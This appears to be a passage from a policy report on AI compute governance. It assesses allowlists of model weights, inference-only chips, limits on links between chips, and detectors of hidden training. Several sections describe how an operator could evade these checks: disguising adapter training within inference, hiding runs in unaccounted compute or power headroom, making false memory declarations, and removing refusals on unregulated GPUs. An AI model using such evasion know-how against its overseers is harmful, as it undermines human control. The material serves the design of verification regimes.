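In case A, an enclave can run an approved quantisation tool on the parent and sign the copy within minutes. Case B suits this route best because correcting an adapter would take another hour or two instead of another month. In case C, an enclave can do the merge and certify that both inputs were on the allowlist, but the merged model still has to pass its own tests.

D would pass every step until the refusal test, which it would fail, and the enclave would withhold its weights. This achieves little if the parent is public, because D's maker can train the same model on an uncontrolled chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest releasing models in an encrypted form that only rule-enforcing chips can read, so that D's maker would have nothing to train elsewhere. But this would end open release as people now understand it, and it would not protect parents that anyone can already download.

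The enclave removes one of E's main difficulties because it can generate the answers and update the weights internally. The 1,000 intermediate checkpoints never have to run on an ordinary controlled chip, and only the final one needs an entry. The program could also pause at set amounts of compute to run tests, as Petrie and colleagues propose. However, E uses about 1,000 chips across many machines, and the published measurements of protected training cover at most eight chips in one machine. The final checkpoint would still need human review.

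F has no parent model to check. The enclave can certify that training began from random numbers, used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and drew on a particular set of 2 trillion tokens, but it can't determine who or what wrote them. If a powerful model produced the text on ordinary hardware, the certificate would be accurate but wouldn't mention that model. The authority could require signed receipts for AI-generated text, but a developer could present such text as human writing, and no auditor could read 2 trillion tokens to check.

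## Inference-only restrictions

Under this route, most controlled chips may run listed models but not train models, so new weights come only from a few licensed training sites. This means far fewer new checkpoints, so the authority can examine each one closely. The licensed sites could be certified enclaves or ordinary data centres under inspection.

Proposals for this route often run together three separate claims:

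- **This chip cannot train.** This is a property of the hardware, and it holds wherever the chip goes.
- **This site is not training.** This describes what the chips are doing, so someone has to keep checking it.
- **Weights trained elsewhere will not load here.** This is the allowlist's own hash check, and it doesn't stop anyone from training.

A chip that can't train, or a site that isn't training, can still run a dangerous model trained elsewhere. A perfect hash check would also prevent training, because the first update would produce weights that aren't on the allowlist. But the chip relies on the operator to declare which memory holds weights, and a false declaration would leave the changing weights unchecked.

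### Chips that are poor at training

Training needs more from a chip than inference does. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, it requires backward operations, which calculate how each weight contributed to an error, and optimiser updates, which then correct the weights. Training also needs more memory and greater numerical precision. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) reports that training typically uses 16-bit numbers and batches of thousands of examples, while inference often uses 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and batches of 1 to 128.

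A designer could therefore make training slow by leaving out memory or high-precision arithmetic. Case F, the new model with 7 billion parameters, takes 14 gigabytes to run at 16 bits per weight. Training it with a common optimiser takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes, because the chip also stores a correction for each weight, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Adapter training needs much less memory, since it stores these extra values only for the adapter. A memory limit that rules out training F would still leave room to train an adapter on the same model.

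Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimate that developing them would take one to four years. They warn that people could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort, and cite a blog post in which someone did this with Amazon's Inferentia. A future inference-only chip would have to be deliberately inefficient at training to be credible. Some existing chips may already qualify because they carry out operations in an inflexible order.

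The most restrictive design fixes one model's weights in the circuit, so no weights need to be loaded or checked. Gloria Z considers this theoretically possible but unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because each model would require its own manufacturing process and developers release new models often. A developer who found a fault in the model would have to replace the chips.

Some chip designers are moving in the opposite direction. *Mutable Inference* (2026) concerns accelerators for models that keep learning while in use. If such chips became common, an inference-only rule would exclude mainstream products.

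### Limits on the links between chips

An authority can also restrict training-capable chips by limiting how fast they communicate with each other. In large training runs, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, the corrections to each weight, which take up about as much space as the model. During inference, the copies work independently, and only text needs to enter and leave.

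Scher and Thiergart worked out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that trained in groups of 128 chips, with 6.2 seconds for each step. At 2 bytes per gradient, each group has to send

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes a second

and receive as much. Inference on the same group needs about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. After allowing for training methods that communicate far less often, they suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second. Loading the model through such a link would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a fast connection now and then, perhaps every 48 hours. An allowlist would help here, because the network equipment could open the fast connection only for files with listed digests.

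Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small prototype with two machines and four A100 GPUs. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes a second, close to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which machines synchronise only occasionally, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They concluded that the limit still held, but warn that the prototype lacks realism and that the approach has major drawbacks.

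The main drawback for an allowlist is that the limit doesn't apply within a group. At the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a group of 128 chips could train F in 19 days, or do the computing for case E's reinforcement-learning run in 45 days, without exchanging gradients with any other group. The hospital's adapter in case B needs only one chip.

Smaller groups of chips would slow such runs but make large models harder to serve. The rule would also need physical enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues note that customers have linked large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. They suggest encrypted connections that cap how many chips can work together.

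### Telling training from inference

If a site's chips and links would allow training, an inspector has to work out what the operator is using them for. Four studies from 2026 tried to do this without reading the operator's code or data.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and classified five-second recordings as training, inference or other work.

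*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but trained its detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole site. Its method looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute and then communicate about once a second.

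| Study | Signal | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one GPU | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |

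Even with these seemingly high rates, a detector would misjudge many chips at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, so about 300 of 10,000 GPUs running only permitted work would look like training at any moment. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. If that rate held for 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need a second, more reliable test before accusing anyone.

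Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, found that the hardest disguise to detect was adapter training mixed with inference. Adapter training changes few weights, so the update leaves only a brief trace. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. That might deter the developer of case E, who would lose days or weeks. It is less likely to deter someone making case D, the copy with its refusals trained away, because that takes only about an hour without a disguise.

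The inspector also has to trust the signal. A chip's own readings pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs protected hardware to report them. An outside probe avoids this problem, but Kimpson's detector depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector never raised an alarm for one kind of hidden training.

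A site meter is easier to install than thousands of probes, but it has so far worked only on simulated data. It detects the rhythm of training but not whether the run is permitted, so an operator licensed for small fine-tuning jobs would set it off by doing permitted work. The strongest disguise in the study escaped detection for a day in 13 per cent of runs, though in a small experiment it required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

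### Recomputing sampled outputs

An inspector can get stronger evidence by having some of a cluster's outputs recomputed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes devices on every cable in and out of a cluster that hash all the data passing through, so that an inspector can later ask for the data behind any hash. *If you can't trust then verify* describes the next step, in which the inspector picks outputs thousands of times a day and a secure machine inside the data centre recomputes each one from its input.

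Under an allowlist, the machine that recomputes a random sample of outputs would use the listed weights. If the operator had secretly run a different model, the recomputed answer would usually differ. If 0.1 per cent of outputs came from an unlisted model, 3,000 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, however many outputs the site produces. Recomputation is a useful backup for the chip's own hash check because it doesn't depend on the chip's report being accurate.

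Recomputed answers don't always match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that current prototypes can't verify about 1 per cent of output traffic. A larger gap is that the auditor samples only what leaves the cluster, and so would miss a training job that sends nothing out. The auditor therefore also has to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all the site's computing or memory. The post's author thinks both kinds of check are probably workable, but at the time of writing knew of no prototype that was accurate enough.

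### What 1 per cent of a data centre can do

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and the auditor can account for 99 per cent of their work. The rest amounts to

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

At that rate, a hidden run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's ceiling for any training, in about 115 days. At the more realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU, it would take about 290 days. E would take 58 days and D about half a minute. The auditor would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the site's capacity to make the 10²⁴ FLOP run last more than a year at full speed.

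Power readings alone can't do this. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from A100 GPUs to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could not rule out. Energy per operation varies widely with the number format and the values being multiplied, so an operator could do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for other work.

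In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, exceeding 100 per cent because it may use a faster number format. With the tightest extra checks, including repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. If 5.9 per cent applied across the whole data centre, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. These are upper limits on what an operator could hide, and a real training run might not reach them.

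Computation is harder to account for at licensed training sites. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who exaggerated this repetition could hide a second run in the difference. Link limits avoid the problem because they restrict what a group of chips can connect to, regardless of what the operator has declared.

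The hash check makes a hidden training run less useful, because controlled chips would not run the resulting model. The operator would have to run it on chips outside the scheme or defeat the check as well.

### Where inference ends and training begins

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors could verify, now or soon, how computing is divided between training and inference. Verifying this is a reasonable goal for the largest pretraining runs, but it is less useful for deciding which changes to a model to allow, because training and inference overlap.

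Reinforcement learning is the clearest example, because most of its compute can go to generating answers, which is ordinary inference. If three quarters of E's compute went to this, a monitor that correctly identified every operation would still classify most of the run as permitted. The hash check would stop E on ordinary chips, because each update produces unlisted weights.

Some training methods have no backward pass. They score the answers of slightly altered copies of a model and move the weights towards the copies that did better. These methods have usually been less efficient for large models, but the computation they run on a chip is almost entirely inference. Again, the digest would reveal the change in the weights, while a power meter might not.

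Conversely, behaviour can change while the approved weights stay the same. A prompt can give a model a new role or task, and a retrieved document can supply knowledge that its training left out, as with the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested. An adapter also changes behaviour, but the list can include its digest, which isn't feasible for prompts and documents because they are different for every request.

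The authority could extend the list to the software around a model. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes checks that a site runs only approved models and scaffolds, the programs that supply a model with prompts and tools. Approving scaffolds would cover a company's fixed instructions but not the requests users type. To check those, an auditor would need access to the text, including the hospital's questions about patients.

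*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation as models gain more from extra computing while they answer. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that accurately knowing the share of computing used for training is not enough to tell whether a country is keeping to an agreement. For an allowlist, it is more useful to know which weights a chip is running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the full paper on hashing a cluster's traffic, leaves regulators to decide which weights to permit.

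### Fewer evaluations and fewer people who can adapt models

The main benefit is a much shorter queue. If the licensed sites finished ten models a day, instead of the 2,500 that people now publish, a 30-day review would leave 300 models waiting instead of 75,000. Evaluating each model at $10,000 would cost about $37 million a year instead of $9 billion. The authority could then afford expert testing for the riskiest models.

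This saving applies only to models that need training. Making quantised copies and merges takes only simple arithmetic that any computer can do, so people would keep making them on machines that no AI chip rule covers. The authority would still need an automatic way to add conversions to the allowlist.

People who now adapt models on their own equipment would lose the most. A hobbyist could no longer train an adapter at home on a controlled chip, and a small company would need permission to train a model on its own records. The hospital would have to send patients' notes to a licensed site or go without its tool. Speakers of languages that the main developers serve badly would depend on a licensed site accepting their project.

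Safety researchers would lose access as well. They train models to misbehave to study emergent misalignment or test defences against harmful fine-tuning. A licensed site would block this work if it withheld every model that failed a refusal test, so the authority would need an exception that let researchers study such models without removing them from the site.

Training adapters would require little computing capacity. A thousand jobs like the hospital's would take about 1,000 GPU-hours a day, which 42 H100s could supply. Applications, identity checks and data transfers would probably cause more delay than the training.

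Large runs are different because each one occupies many chips for days. If a site handles one run at a time, requests arrive at random and run lengths vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = average run length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the site is busy. With six-day runs, a site that is busy half the time has an average wait of six days. At 90 per cent, the wait is 54 days. The operator has a strong reason to keep the site busy, since 1,000 idle H100s cost $96,000 a day at $4 an hour each. The authority could license more sites, but every extra site needs inspection and creates another place to hide a run.

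Licensed operators could also favour their own models. The companies best able to run a secure training site are likely to be large AI developers, and their smaller competitors would have to ask them for training time. The authority could require equal access and published prices, as regulators sometimes do for electricity networks.

### Cases A to F

The table assumes that ordinary controlled chips can't train and that every chip in the scheme checks digests.

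| Case | Where someone could make it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, quantised copy | Any computer with enough memory | Automatic listing if an approved tool made it |
| B, hospital's adapter | A licensed site | About an hour of training, plus the wait for a place |
| C, merge | Any computer with enough memory | A test of its own before listing |
| D, refusals removed | Any suitable GPU outside the scheme | Refusal on controlled chips |
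| E, reinforcement learning | A licensed site | Six days on 1,000 H100s, plus the wait and a full review |
| F, new small model | A licensed site | Two and a half days on 1,000 H100s, plus the wait and a full review |

The training restrictions add the most protection in cases E and F. Making either kind of model in secret would take many chips running for weeks, which gives inspectors time to notice. Even if inspectors missed it, controlled chips would not run the finished model.

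The restrictions are badly matched to the risks of B and D. The hospital obeys the rule and can no longer train on its own chips. D's maker needs only one older GPU for about an hour, and every data-centre GPU already sold for training can still train. Only the hash check keeps D from running on controlled chips, and it would do so even if those chips could train. Neither the restrictions nor the hash check applies to a user who prompts the approved parent to behave like D.
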